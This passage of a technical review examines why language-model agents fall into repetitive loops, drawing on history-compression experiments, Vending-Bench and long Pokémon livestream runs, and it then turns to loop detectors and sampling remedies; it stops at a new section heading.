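Runs with loops failed more often than runs without them in all six models for which the researchers compared the two. Under compression, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, as in the joint testing exercise. Training Qwen3-8B to stop looping barely changed its success rate, but two larger models solved about seven percentage points more tasks after similar training. Loops therefore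 probably caused some of the larger models' failures, but mostly accompanied the smallest model's failures without causing them.

### Better scores with less history

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested Qwen3-8B on eight kinds of task and compared several ways of managing its history. One was a sliding window that keeps only the latest six rounds, where a round is one observation and one response. Another was periodic clearing, which lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then deletes all but the latest round. These two policies give the model about the same amount of history on average.

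| Task | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (find the goal, seeing only nearby walls) | 39.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 |
| ALFWorld (household chores in text) | 61.0 | 68.2 | 67.7 |
| WebShop (buy a product that fits a description) | 23.3 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| TextCraft (craft items from recipes) | 67.5 | 71.3 | 82.3 |
| FrozenLake (cross a grid without falling into a hole) | 63.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
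| Hangman | 75.1 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| 2048 (merge numbered tiles) | 65.6 | 66.9 | 70.9 |
| Rush Hour (slide cars out of the way) | 40.3 | 45.8 | 50.2 |
| **Average** | **54.4** | **64.9** | **68.9** |

Full history did worst on every task. The maze contributes a lot to the average, but without it the six-round window would still lead by seven points. The term "full" is slightly inaccurate, since the harness kept at most 20 rounds in 2048 and FrozenLake.

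Very short histories did badly as well. When the harness cleared the history whenever it reached two rounds, the average was 62.2. It rose to 66.4 with a limit of three rounds and 68.7 with six, and levelled off after that. Keeping more rounds after each clearing also hurt. With the limit at 12, the average fell from 68.9 when the harness kept one round to 62.1 when it kept six. Adding summaries of the deleted rounds made no difference on average (68.8), so the benefit seems to have come from the deletion.

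Llama-3.1-8B also did better with a six-round window, scoring 58.6 against 48.3 with full history. GPT-4o-mini gained much less, scoring 66.0 with the window and 64.6 with full history. On two tasks it did clearly better with full history, scoring 62.0 against 52.5 on ALFWorld and 45.5 against 37.8 on WebShop.

### Conversational inertia

Wan and colleagues attribute the harm from long histories to what they call conversational inertia, the model's tendency to treat its own earlier responses as examples to imitate. Their evidence comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it writes the next one. When Qwen3-8B wrote the tenth token of a response, for example, it attended unusually strongly to tokens near the tenth position in its previous responses. This pattern appears as diagonal lines on a chart of attention.

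As the history grew, the model's attention shifted from its instructions to its own responses, while its attention to the observations stayed about the same. Periodically clearing the history reduced diagonal attention by 7%.

These measurements are consistent with copying, but they don't prove that copying lowered the scores, and Wan and colleagues don't claim otherwise. An agent that writes every response in the same format would probably show some diagonal attention anyway, because tokens in the same position in each response have similar functions.

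A test in the maze is more direct. The researchers started the agent from one fixed position with four moves already in its history, either a sensible route (left, left, up, up) or a pointless one (right, left, right, left). They then let it take up to 60 steps, and ran each version 64 times. After the pointless start, the agent succeeded in 2 runs (3.1%) with a six-round window and in 21 runs (32.8%) with periodic clearing.

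The planted moves had left the six-round window after six steps, yet they still affected the remaining 54 steps. The agent most likely copied them before they disappeared, then copied its copies. A sliding window can keep a loop going this way for as long as the run lasts, whereas clearing the history down to a single round removes the pattern. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a saturated window, but it covers only one position in one maze.

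Wan and colleagues then trained the model to resist the pull. At each state, they generated one action from the long history and another from the last six rounds, and discarded the pair if the actions matched. They carried out the long-history action to reach the next state, so any bad habits the model had developed stayed in the run. They then trained the model to prefer the short-history action when shown the short history. This took only 8,000 such pairs, with no rewards or correct answers.

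For Qwen3-8B, this raised the average from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing and from 54.4 to 59.0 with full history. Diagonal attention fell by about 11%. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.6 points with clearing and lost 0.4 with full history.

The study reports how often each model repeated its last action overall, but not how often agents looped under each kind of memory. In TextCraft, Qwen3-8B repeated its last action 28% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 6%. Yet both models gained about ten points on average from the six-round window, so immediate repetition can't be the whole reason a shorter history helped.

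### Very long histories

Most of these histories were far from filling a modern context window. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on much longer ones. It had models play 25 text adventures from the 1980s for up to 500 steps each and kept the entire history, which could exceed 100,000 tokens.

As the history grew, the agents became more likely to repeat earlier actions than to form new plans, and some got stuck walking in circles. They also misremembered what they had done. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had followed up, which were still in the context. Google's researchers had noticed similar repetition in Gemini during its Pokémon run.

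A complete record didn't prevent loops in these games, but the evidence doesn't show that the long record caused them. Phan and colleagues describe the repetition without counting it, and they didn't test agents with a shorter memory for comparison. Repetition would probably increase late in a game anyway, once the agent had solved every puzzle it could. When the researchers gave GPT-5 another 300 steps without hints, its progress rose only from 37.8% to 41.2%.

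Backlund and Petersson (2025) compared memory sizes in *Vending-Bench*, where an agent runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and collecting the takings. The agent sees only the latest part of its history but can also keep notes. They tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger memories. They ran each size only five times, and results varied a great deal between runs, so this is suggestive at best.

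The individual runs are more informative about getting stuck. In one, o3-mini stopped calling its tools and wrote that it would advance to the next day. The harness reminded it to use its tools, but it kept writing nearly the same sentence for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. The messages were so short that a 30,000-token memory probably still contained some of the model's earlier, correct tool calls hundreds of messages into the loop. If so, the loop had been running for a long time before its own messages filled the window.

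Gemini 2.0 Flash got stuck after concluding that its business had failed, and it wrote hundreds of useless replies. Eventually it began to narrate its situation as a story about an agent listlessly checking its inbox. Later it inferred from the date on an email that its stock had arrived, and it started selling again. Nothing in the simulation had forced the change, and a chance variation in the text seems to have ended the loop.

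Backlund and Petersson argue that a full memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between the average day sales stopped and the average day the memory filled. But the correlation is this low almost entirely because of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory filled. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81.

The higher figure isn't good evidence for the opposite view either, because each run had a fixed number of messages, so a model that used few messages per day would fill its memory later and also have more days to sell. The gaps for individual models are more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory had filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled. A full memory was therefore neither necessary for a breakdown nor enough to cause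 one straight away.

### What one compression does

Two runs of the same agent can diverge by chance, so comparing whole runs is an imprecise way to study compression. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, instead stopped an agent just before its harness compressed the history, saved the state of the environment, and continued from there several times with the original history and several times with the summary.

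The agent, MiniMax-M3, worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where it could usually look up forgotten information again. Across 590 such points and 4,640 continuations, the summary led to about 11 more failed actions per 100 continuations at the first step. It also led to about 3 more exact repeats of earlier actions per 100 at that step, and the increase was larger at the second step. Both effects were still present at the fifth and final step.

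This is good evidence that compression itself causes some repetition, since everything else was the same. The effect is much smaller than in the record-deletion test, where repeats rose from 3.3% to 48.8%. In that test, the researchers deleted the record of one particular call and then checked whether the agent made the same call again. A typical summary removes less of what the agent needs next.

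Summaries also made the agent worse at noticing that it had finished. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent using summaries ended the task at the right point in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% when it had the full history and 77.2% when the harness had cut the older part. Keeping the latest steps word for word apparently helped the agent track its progress.

However, whether cutting or summarizing solved more tasks depended on the model. On 168 test tasks with a budget of 4,096 tokens, MiniMax-M3 solved 85.7% with full history, 71.4% with ordinary summaries and 63.7% with cutting. Kimi-K2.7-Code did better with cutting, solving 58.3%, compared with 46.1% with ordinary summaries.

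In a follow-up, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, let the continuations run to the end of the task. For each compression, they calculated the harm

$$H = Q(\text{full history}) - Q(\text{summary}),$$

where $Q$ is the chance of success from that point if no further compression takes place. They prove that the total loss of success from compression equals the expected sum of these harms over a run.

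Most compressions did little damage, and the harm came mainly from a few bad summaries. Of the 197 compressions, 151 made the rest of the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps. Only 11 lowered the probability of success by more than 0.5.

Compression also made results less consistent. With tighter budgets, the number of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 solved in all three attempts fell sharply, while the number they solved at least once fell more slowly. An agent would produce this pattern if it occasionally lost an important fact and sometimes recovered it.

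### Why the results conflict

The CodeGym study measured loops and the inertia study measured scores, and an agent can loop more while scoring higher. When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature of their compressed agent to 0.7, it looped in more runs (63.3% instead of 57.3%) but also solved more tasks (29.3% instead of 25.1%). The difference in measures can't fully explain the conflict between the studies, because shortening the history lowered Qwen3-8B's success in CodeGym and raised it in the other eight environments.

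A more promising explanation is what the shortened history still contained. The standard harness in the CodeGym study kept a summary and the six latest messages, or about three rounds, while Wan and colleagues kept six whole rounds in their sliding window.

Both studies tried almost the same policy, which cuts the history from 12 rounds to six. In CodeGym, the loop rate rose from 29.0% to 37.0%. The cut happened in only 44% of runs, so if the others were unaffected, the rise within those runs was about 18 points. The same calculation for ordinary summaries gives 29 points, so the milder cut increased looping less. Success fell from 31.7% to 28.3%, which could be due to chance. In the inertia study, the cut raised the average score from 54.4 to 62.1. The amount of history left can therefore explain part of the difference between the studies, but probably not all of it.

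The CodeGym agent also used greedy decoding, while Wan and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8 to avoid the loops that deterministic choices can cause. Random choices could have helped their short-memory agents escape saturated windows, making forgetting less harmful. But their full-history agents used the same temperature and still did worse than the short-memory ones. The CodeGym agent's higher loop rate at 0.7 also suggests that randomness doesn't cancel the effect of compression, although nobody ran it at that temperature with a complete history.

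Some tasks require the agent to remember more than others. Hangman displays the letters already guessed, and 2048 and Rush Hour show the whole board after every move, so the agent loses little when it forgets earlier steps. In CodeGym, the answer may depend on the results of many earlier calls, and no later observation repeats them. The effect can be large, as in AppWorld, where MiniMax-M3 with a shortened history solved nearly as many easy tasks as it did with the full history (92.1% against 95.6%) but less than half as many hard ones (33.3% against 75.4%).

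Individual ALFWorld tasks differ in the same way. Wan and colleagues ran 50 of them 16 times each with periodic clearing, which lets the agent see up to 12 rounds, and with a six-round window. Success rates differed by at least 30 points on ten tasks, and periodic clearing did better on nine of them. One of those nine required the agent to remember which objects it had already inspected. The six-round window did better on another task, where the agent with more history decided that the task was impossible and kept trying to exit until the harness cleared its record.

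But if a task requires the agent to keep track of little, that would explain only why a long history doesn't help, not why it hurts. This explanation also doesn't fit the maze, where the agent has to remember walls it can no longer see and yet gained the most from a shorter history. The task alone also can't explain why full history helped GPT-4o-mini in ALFWorld and WebShop but hurt Qwen3-8B.

The length of the runs may account for more. With a complete history, the CodeGym agent took only about 12 steps per task. Wan and colleagues allowed between 40 and 120 rounds, and their full histories could hold up to 60. A pattern of copied actions has much more time to build up over 60 rounds than over 12. Both findings could be right if an agent with a very short memory forgets what it has tried, while one that keeps a long, repetitive record starts to imitate it. The poor scores at both extremes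 in the inertia study support this, but no one has tested it by varying history length on the same tasks and counting loops.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Shortening an agent's history removes both the facts about what it has tried and the wording of its past actions. An experiment could remove them separately. Researchers would save the environment at points where an agent has just begun to loop, as Min and colleagues did at points where the history was compressed, and continue from each point with four versions of the history.

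| | Agent's own wording kept | Agent's own wording removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Results kept** | The full transcript | A neutral list of what the agent tried and what happened |
| **Results removed** | The agent's past actions, with every result blanked out | Only the latest round |

They would need to run each version many times, at temperatures of 0 and 0.8, on short and long histories from both CodeGym and ALFWorld. For each, they would estimate $q$, the chance of leaving the loop at the next step, and record whether the agent finished the task.

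If agents stay stuck because they forget, $q$ should be higher in the top row, whichever wording the history uses. If they stay stuck because they copy themselves, $q$ should be higher in the right-hand column, and the gap between columns should widen as the history gets longer. If both causes matter, the neutral list should do best.

Existing results give a hint about one part of the table. When Chen and colleagues replaced the exact record of a call with a one-line statement of the action and its result, Qwen3-8B repeated the call about as often, 17.6% of the time compared with 15.3% before. Gumaan, however, found that a similar replacement removed most of the tendency to repeat in much smaller models. The CodeGym test changed the record of only one call, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model's context held 30 copies of the same mistake.

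## What did the long Pokémon runs show about getting unstuck?

Most of the experiments so far end after a few dozen steps, so they don't show what happens to an agent that stays stuck for weeks. The longest public record of stuck agents comes from livestreams of language models playing Pokémon. Nobody controlled the conditions, but some of these runs lasted more than 100,000 steps, and viewers wrote down where the agents got stuck and how they got out.

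Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are almost identical Game Boy games from 1996. The player walks through towns, caves and buildings, trains a team of creatures for battles, collects eight badges and then beats the champion. Many paths stay closed until the player finds the right item or teaches a creature the right skill.

### Claude's first runs

David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red in early 2025. At each step, the model received a screenshot and some text from the game's memory, such as the name of the current location, wrote out its reasoning, and then pressed buttons or named a tile to walk to. When the history grew too long, the harness replaced it with a summary. Claude also kept notes that remained available after the history was summarized, and a second instance of the model, the critic, reviewed its progress. An overlay helped Claude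 interpret the pixel art, but according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Claude still had to work out its position again after every move.

In one run, Claude took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels. At its usual pace of about 250 steps an hour, that is nearly 20,000 steps. Later in the same run, it never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill, and the run ended after 35,000 steps.

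In the next run, Claude spent 69 hours in and around the cave. The road on both sides of Mt. Moon is called Route 4, and Claude concluded that it could reach the next city without going through the cave. Whenever it wandered deep inside by accident, it lost a battle on purpose so that the game would return it to an earlier healing centre. The critic eventually identified the loop, and Claude went through the cave. When it had to cross Mt. Moon again, it got lost and used a digging skill to return to the entrance more than 100 times.

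The next four Claude models reached the same obstacles faster, but they got no further in the story.

### Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.5, which took over in late 2025, crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. Then it came to a gym behind a small tree that the player has to cut down. It circled the building for about four days, or 8,000 steps, trying to walk through walls and cut through the roof. Eventually it left to do other things. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

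Opus 4.5 next got stuck in Silph Co., an eleven-storey office building where a key card lies on the floor. It had been treating items on the ground as worthless. It searched the floors repeatedly for weeks, but the card was rarely on screen, and when it was, the model often mistook it for an unimportant character. After just over 50,000 steps it picked up the card, for no reason viewers could identify.

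Claude spent another 112,000 steps in a mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open some barriers and close others. It couldn't keep track of which switch did what, and viewers thought it found the key by luck. By about 230,000 steps, Claude was in Victory Road, the last cave, where the player must push boulders onto switches in the floor. It was still there when Opus 4.6 came out and Hershey restarted the game.

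Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, a method that takes far longer on the larger, later puzzles. Opus 4.7 could recognise the switches, and it finished the game in May 2026. It still spent nearly a day on one puzzle before it kept pushing the boulder left, although its notes already recorded a switch on that side.

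### Gemini, GPT and the screenshot-only runs

Other models had finished similar games much earlier, with more help. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built a harness for Gemini 2.5 Pro and streamed it playing Pokémon Blue. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model finished the game in May 2025 after 813 hours, and a second run took 406.5 hours.

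Zhang's harness read the game's memory and gave the model a text map of every tile it had explored, with the number of times it had visited each. The harness summarised the history every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000. Every 25 turns, a critic read the same context and looked for mistakes. The model could also hand a maze or a boulder puzzle to a separate instance of Gemini with specialised instructions.

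Later models needed less of this help. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang raced the two models through Pokémon Crystal, a longer game. Gemini 3 Pro finished the game while Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory*. In spring 2026, Gemini also finished Pokémon Blue without the map or the puzzle-solving helpers, though it could still write its own path-finding programs.

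In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had completed Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, using only raw screenshots. The model had no maps, navigation aids or text from the game's memory. The announcement includes a time-lapse video of the whole game but no step count, number of attempts or description of how the agent's memory worked.

The following month, a developer, Hu (2026), tried to reproduce the start of this run in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Hu gave Fable 5 one screenshot per turn, a tool for pressing buttons and a page of notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the whole history with a summary. Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. A window of at most 20 turns was therefore enough for steady progress, at least with notes and in this game.

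In September 2026, a system called Jev finished Pokémon Red in under a week by picking its moves from a list of choices. Jev isn't a language model, but a language model, Claude Opus 5, coached it through its dead ends, as Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*.

### Lost history and false notes

Some of these agents stayed stuck because they had lost information. Claude 3.7 once lost a battle near Mt. Moon, woke up at an earlier healing centre, and wrongly concluded that it had already crossed the cave. It then deleted all its notes on the route. Opus 4.6 wrote down what a Victory Road switch looked like, and this note helped it with the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files.

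The visit counts in Zhang's map protect against this kind of loss, much as coloured nodes help an explorer with no memory of its own, but only if the agent uses them. An independent developer who marked every visited tile with a coloured square found that Claude 3.7 mostly ignored the squares. It used them better in a forest maze after the developer told it to use "depth-first search", a standard way of exploring a maze systematically, but it lost confidence and gave up just short of the exit.

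False notes can be worse than missing ones because they outlast the context window. In an early test of Hu's harness, a small model wrote in its notes that movement failed in every direction. It kept acting on this note, despite what the screen showed, for the remaining 1,800 or more turns, until Hu abandoned the run. Hu then added an instruction to treat notes as past guesses and to retest any note that describes the game as frozen.

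Agents also tend to write notes about the wrong things. A viewer of the early Claude runs observed that the model wrote down one mistaken theory after another while it was stuck. Once it did the right thing, the problem seemed easy, and it wrote one note about the solution or none. Its notes also led it back to the places they mentioned often, increasingly so the longer it was stuck, even though a place it had visited many times was unlikely to hold the exit.

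Google's researchers call a similar problem in Gemini "context poisoning". False statements about the game spread through the model's goals and summaries, and removing them could take a very long time. In one case, the model planned to walk in and out of a house to try to make a guard blocking the entrance move. The critic didn't reliably prevent such ideas and sometimes caused them. The developer who tested the coloured squares also used a critic, which helped on balance but repeated a false claim from the main conversation.

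Newer models keep better notes. Hu cites Anthropic's comparison of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had three badges. Opus 4.5 also got through the Safari Zone, a large park with a step limit, much faster than viewers had expected because it searched systematically and recorded the results.

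Anthropic reports a related result in the card game Slay the Spire. Access to files that persist between sessions improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Both models had the same kind of memory, so the difference presumably came from how they used it.

### What the agents couldn't see or wouldn't believe

A perfect memory wouldn't have helped much with the tree at the gym if Claude never recognised it as a tree it could cut. The same is true of the key card in Silph Co. and the switches in Victory Road. Gemini largely avoided this problem because its harness described the screen in text. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, Gemini played about as well as before.

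But poor vision doesn't fully explain Claude's trouble either, because what the model was looking for also seemed to affect what it noticed. Some viewers noticed that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could see the Victory Road switch as an unusual tile but dismissed it as decoration. Opus 4.5 often walked past the tree at the gym while looking for an open path, then identified the tree minutes later on its way back.

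Opus 4.5 spent about 9,000 steps stuck at one spot in an underground hideout, where the only way forward was by two arrow tiles that led left. It was trying to reach an elevator to the right. It stood beside the tiles dozens of times, but viewers counted fewer than five times when it seemed to notice them. *Gemini 2.5* describes the same pattern in the other agent, which had the most trouble with mazes where the goal looks close but the route starts by leading away from it.

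Some fixed beliefs came from training. In Red and Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, the guard wants tea, which doesn't exist in the originals. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea. Changing the length of the context window would not remove this belief, because the model could produce it again from its weights. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game. This seems to have prevented several such errors, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

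People with normal memories get stuck in these games too. Some children who played Pokémon Red couldn't leave the first building because they had to stand on a mat and press down, and there were no on-screen instructions to do this. The remake made the mat easier to spot.

### When remembering made things worse

The developer who tried the coloured squares ran OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 in nearly the same harness. o3 remembered its own context better than the other two, but it also got stuck more persistently. At the start of the game, the player chooses one of three Pokémon from a table. o3 misjudged the table's position by a couple of tiles, remembered the wrong coordinates, and searched that part of the room for hundreds of steps while the table was in plain view. In another case, it mistook something for a healing centre and took 800 steps, costing about $100, without correcting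 the error.

Extra instructions didn't fix this. Claude 3.7, which recalled less, was more likely to say that its earlier claims were nonsense and start again. The developer suspected that o3 might never leave some loops unless the harness periodically wiped its entire context. This is plausible because periodic clearing raised agents' scores in controlled tests, but nobody reported trying this on o3.

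Google's researchers saw a different problem with long histories. Gemini 2.5 Pro can read more than a million tokens, but once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended towards "favoring repeating actions from its vast history rather than synthesizing novel plans". They call this observation anecdotal and give no counts or comparison with a shorter history.

Length alone is unlikely to be the cause. The separate instance that planned routes also often reasoned over more than 100,000 tokens, and it found paths of up to 150 moves. In a maze of arrow tiles where the main agent kept getting trapped, it found the whole route on its first attempt. The comparison is imperfect because the planner's job was narrower. But the planner worked from a map and a specific question, while the main agent also had a long record of its own actions to imitate.

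### Did the chance of escape stay constant?

If an agent's chance of escape, $q$, is small and constant, the agent should stay stuck for a long time and then get out without gradual progress beforehand. This describes Opus 4.5 in Silph Co. fairly well. However, we can learn little about $q$ from a single escape. If the chance was the same at every step, an escape after 50,000 steps is compatible with an average wait of anywhere from about 14,000 to 2 million steps (a 95% confidence interval).

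The Silph Co. case also differs from a dead button, because Claude kept moving between floors and its window kept changing. To escape, it had to come across the card and then pick it up. Suppose it saw the card once every 2,000 steps and picked it up on one occasion in 25. Then

$$q = \frac{1}{2{,}000} \times \frac{1}{25} = \frac{1}{50{,}000}.$$

A better record of the floors Claude had searched could have raised the first factor but not the second, which depended on what Claude thought the card was. These numbers are invented, but they show how an agent can have a tiny, fairly steady chance of escape even when its window isn't saturated.

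Claude 3.7's repeated trips into Mt. Moon look more like the laps in the probability argument. Each trip started at the same entrance and ended when Claude used the same digging skill. If each trip had an independent 3% chance of success, 100 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the actual chance per trip was probably below 3%.

Opus 4.5 probably had a better chance of finding the tree at the gym after its break than before. If the chance had been 1 in 8,000 at every step near the gym, it would have had only about a 1.2% chance of finding the tree within 100 steps of its return. By then, thousands of steps of other work had replaced the failed attempts in its context window, and it may also have approached the tree from a different direction or with different notes. We would expect this if the content of the window had been keeping it stuck, but it happened only once.

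An agent can also become less likely to escape over time if it keeps adding mistaken theories to its notes. This may have happened in the early Claude run that ended in a fruitless search of a city wall, since Claude's notes were almost entirely false by then.

One of Gemini's escapes suggests learning. On a sloping road, it got stuck on a tile that players can normally leave only by pressing buttons faster than the harness allowed. It tried walking, digging and an escape item, and after four hours it thought of using a flying skill that players don't normally need there. At the first run's average pace, four hours is about 500 steps, so the harness had probably summarised the history several times. Even so, the agent moved on to new ideas instead of repeating the ones that had failed.

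People who followed the Claude stream generally agree, from watching rather than counting, that Opus 4.5 and its successors noticed repetition sooner than earlier models, though some found Opus 4.7 a little more stubborn than 4.6. Viewers also estimated that Opus 4.5 acted as though it remembered roughly the last 15 minutes, or about 40 steps at its average pace. It could therefore notice that it had walked into the same wall five times. Touring the eleven floors of Silph Co. takes far more than 40 steps, so it would have had to rely on its notes to recognise a second tour. This would explain how it could break out of short loops quickly and still spend weeks in that building.

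Giving up sooner also caused problems. Opus 4.7 often left a cave when it ran into difficulty, even if it could have solved the cave by persisting. It once went to fetch a skill for lighting up a dark tunnel, but it didn't need the skill because the harness already marked where it could walk. It also moved back and forth between half-finished puzzles. An agent that is likely to leave a loop can still be much less likely to do something useful next.

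### How far the runs can be compared

The streams provide only a handful of runs, and almost every one differed from the others in more than the model.

| Run | Game | Help from the harness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Text map, helper models and critic, with changes during the run | 813 hours, about 106,500 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | The final version of the same harness | 406.5 hours |
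| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Zhang's later harness | About 425 hours |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | A small map and detailed instructions | 108 hours, about 9,500 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Labels on the screen, notes | More than 230,000 steps, unfinished |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | No maps, navigation aids or game data | Not published |

GPT-5.1's 9,500 steps can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 230,000 because the models played different games and a step can contain one button press or many. Hershey let Opus 4.7 enter longer button sequences than earlier models, which lowered its step count. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. Hours are also hard to compare because they depend on the speed of the model and its servers.

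The developers also kept changing the harnesses. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, which compares the two projects, notes that Zhang adjusted Gemini's harness during the first run whenever Gemini ran into difficulties. On the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang asks viewers not to treat the two streams as a serious competition. The second Gemini run was twice as fast, but it used a newer version of the model, the finished harness and new instructions. Hershey removed Claude's critic at some point and gave Opus 4.7 tools for zooming in and saving screenshots.

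Luck made a difference too. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches the digging skill. Earlier models had used that skill to leave caves when they were confused, which reset the puzzles inside. Because Hershey restarted the game when a new model came out, nobody knows how long Opus 4.5 would have needed to get through Victory Road.

All these models had also read about the games in training. Hu found that Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item, and where to collect it, 141 turns before the game first mentioned it, even though Hu's instructions had told the model not to rely on what it remembered. When Hu ran the same model in the same harness on Pokémon Crystal, it failed to get past the first road in 763 turns, including three fresh starts, even though it had understood how the ledges on the road worked, tested the gaps and recorded its failures.

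Hu attributes the difference to how much detail the model remembered about each game. The road may also have been harder, and each game was run only once. But the window, the notes and the model were the same in both runs, so a short memory can't by itself explain why the agent got stuck in only one game. Hu has published the complete log of the FireRed run, including every screenshot and the model's reasoning, so anyone could count how often the model repeated an action that had just failed.

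## What gets an agent out of a loop?

Several of the Pokémon agents got out of their loops by luck. To rely less on luck, a developer has to raise $q$, the chance that the next step leaves the loop. In a saturated window, $q$ stays the same unless the developer changes how the model samples its output, what the model reads, which actions the harness will carry out, or the model's weights. Researchers have tried all four, and many of the remedies reduce repetition, but far fewer help the agent finish more tasks.

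### Noticing the loop

Most remedies need a detector to trigger them. OpenHands' documentation page *agent stuck detector* describes one that is on by default and can halt a run when it finds any of five patterns. A published copy of the OpenHands source code gives the exact rules.

| Pattern | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Same action, same result | Four times in a row |
| Same action, always an error | Three times in a row |
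| Monologue | Three identical messages with no observation between them |
| Two steps that alternate | A, B, A, B, A, B |
| Repeated compression | At least ten compressions, with nothing between two of the latest ones |

The library agent triggers the first rule when it presses the dead button for the fourth time. Its four-step cycle through the website triggers none of the rules, because the alternation rule covers only two-step cycles.

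To decide whether an action is the same as an earlier one, the detector also compares the thought the model wrote with it, along with the tool and the content of the call, according to the documentation. An agent that words its thought differently each time can therefore keep pressing the same button without being detected. The detector can also flag repetition that the agent was told to do. In the documentation's example, the developers tell an agent to run a command five times, and the detector flags it after four. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, a page about a similar tool, lists loops with changing inputs among those the tool misses.

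Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, use a broader rule and a second check for small models that operate a desktop computer. The rule flags an action if it resembles two of the last five, for example a third click near the same spot, or if it continues a cycle of two to four actions. The model then looks at the screen and its recent steps to judge whether it is really stuck. When the rule flagged the second similar action instead of the third, one model's success rate fell from 34.8% to 33.0%, only slightly above the 32.8% it reached with no intervention. The harness was probably interrupting repeats that the task required.

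A step limit needs no detector and ends every loop, but it doesn't change $q$. With $q = 0.01$ and a limit of 100 steps, 37% of stuck agents reach the limit and stop with the task unfinished. In one test on CodeGym, Chen and colleagues ended each run as soon as a detector found the agent stuck. Qwen3-8B then solved 21.7% of tasks instead of 25.1%. Some of the stopped agents would probably have recovered, though chance could explain a gap of about ten tasks in 300. The limit saves money that can pay for a fresh attempt.

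### More random choices

A higher temperature raises $q$ by making unlikely actions more likely. Doubling the library agent's temperature from 1 to 2 cuts the odds of another click from 9:1 to 3:1, so the chance of scrolling rises from 10% to 25%. But it also makes the agent less likely to take good actions it already favors, so it makes sense to raise the temperature only when the agent is stuck.

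*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* (2026) proposes a way to spot trouble early. It measures the entropy of the agent's actions, which is low when the model strongly favours one option:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If an agent has a 90% chance of clicking and a 10% chance of scrolling, its entropy $H$ is about 0.47 bits. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. In agents that later looped, entropy fell gradually below its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. To detect an approaching loop, the researchers compared the agent's recent entropy with that of runs without loops, using the Mann–Whitney U test. The test ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower.

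If this pattern is general, $q$ is already falling long before a detector of repeated calls could trigger. Copying could cause this decline, since each similar action in the window makes another more likely. The agent might also be running out of new things to try. Low entropy isn't always a bad sign, because an agent with a clear next step is also predictable.

The researchers tried two responses. One raises the temperature, and the other replaces the history with a summary.

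| Model | Loop rate, no response | Adaptive temperature | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature removed about 40% of the larger model's loops but only 14% of the smaller one's. Summarising removed fewer loops but preserved accuracy better in strong models. In CodeGym, though, summarising made loops more common. The timing may explain the difference, since the harness summarised whenever the history reached a certain length, even if the agent was doing well, and so threw away useful records along with repetitive ones.

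In CodeGym, sampling at a constant temperature of 0.7 raised both the loop rate and the success rate of Qwen3-8B. A repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, also raised both. With the penalty, the agent looped in 65.7% of runs and solved 29.0% of tasks. The penalty applies to all repeated tokens, so it penalizes tool names that the agent needs again as well as useless repeats.

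### Changing what the model reads

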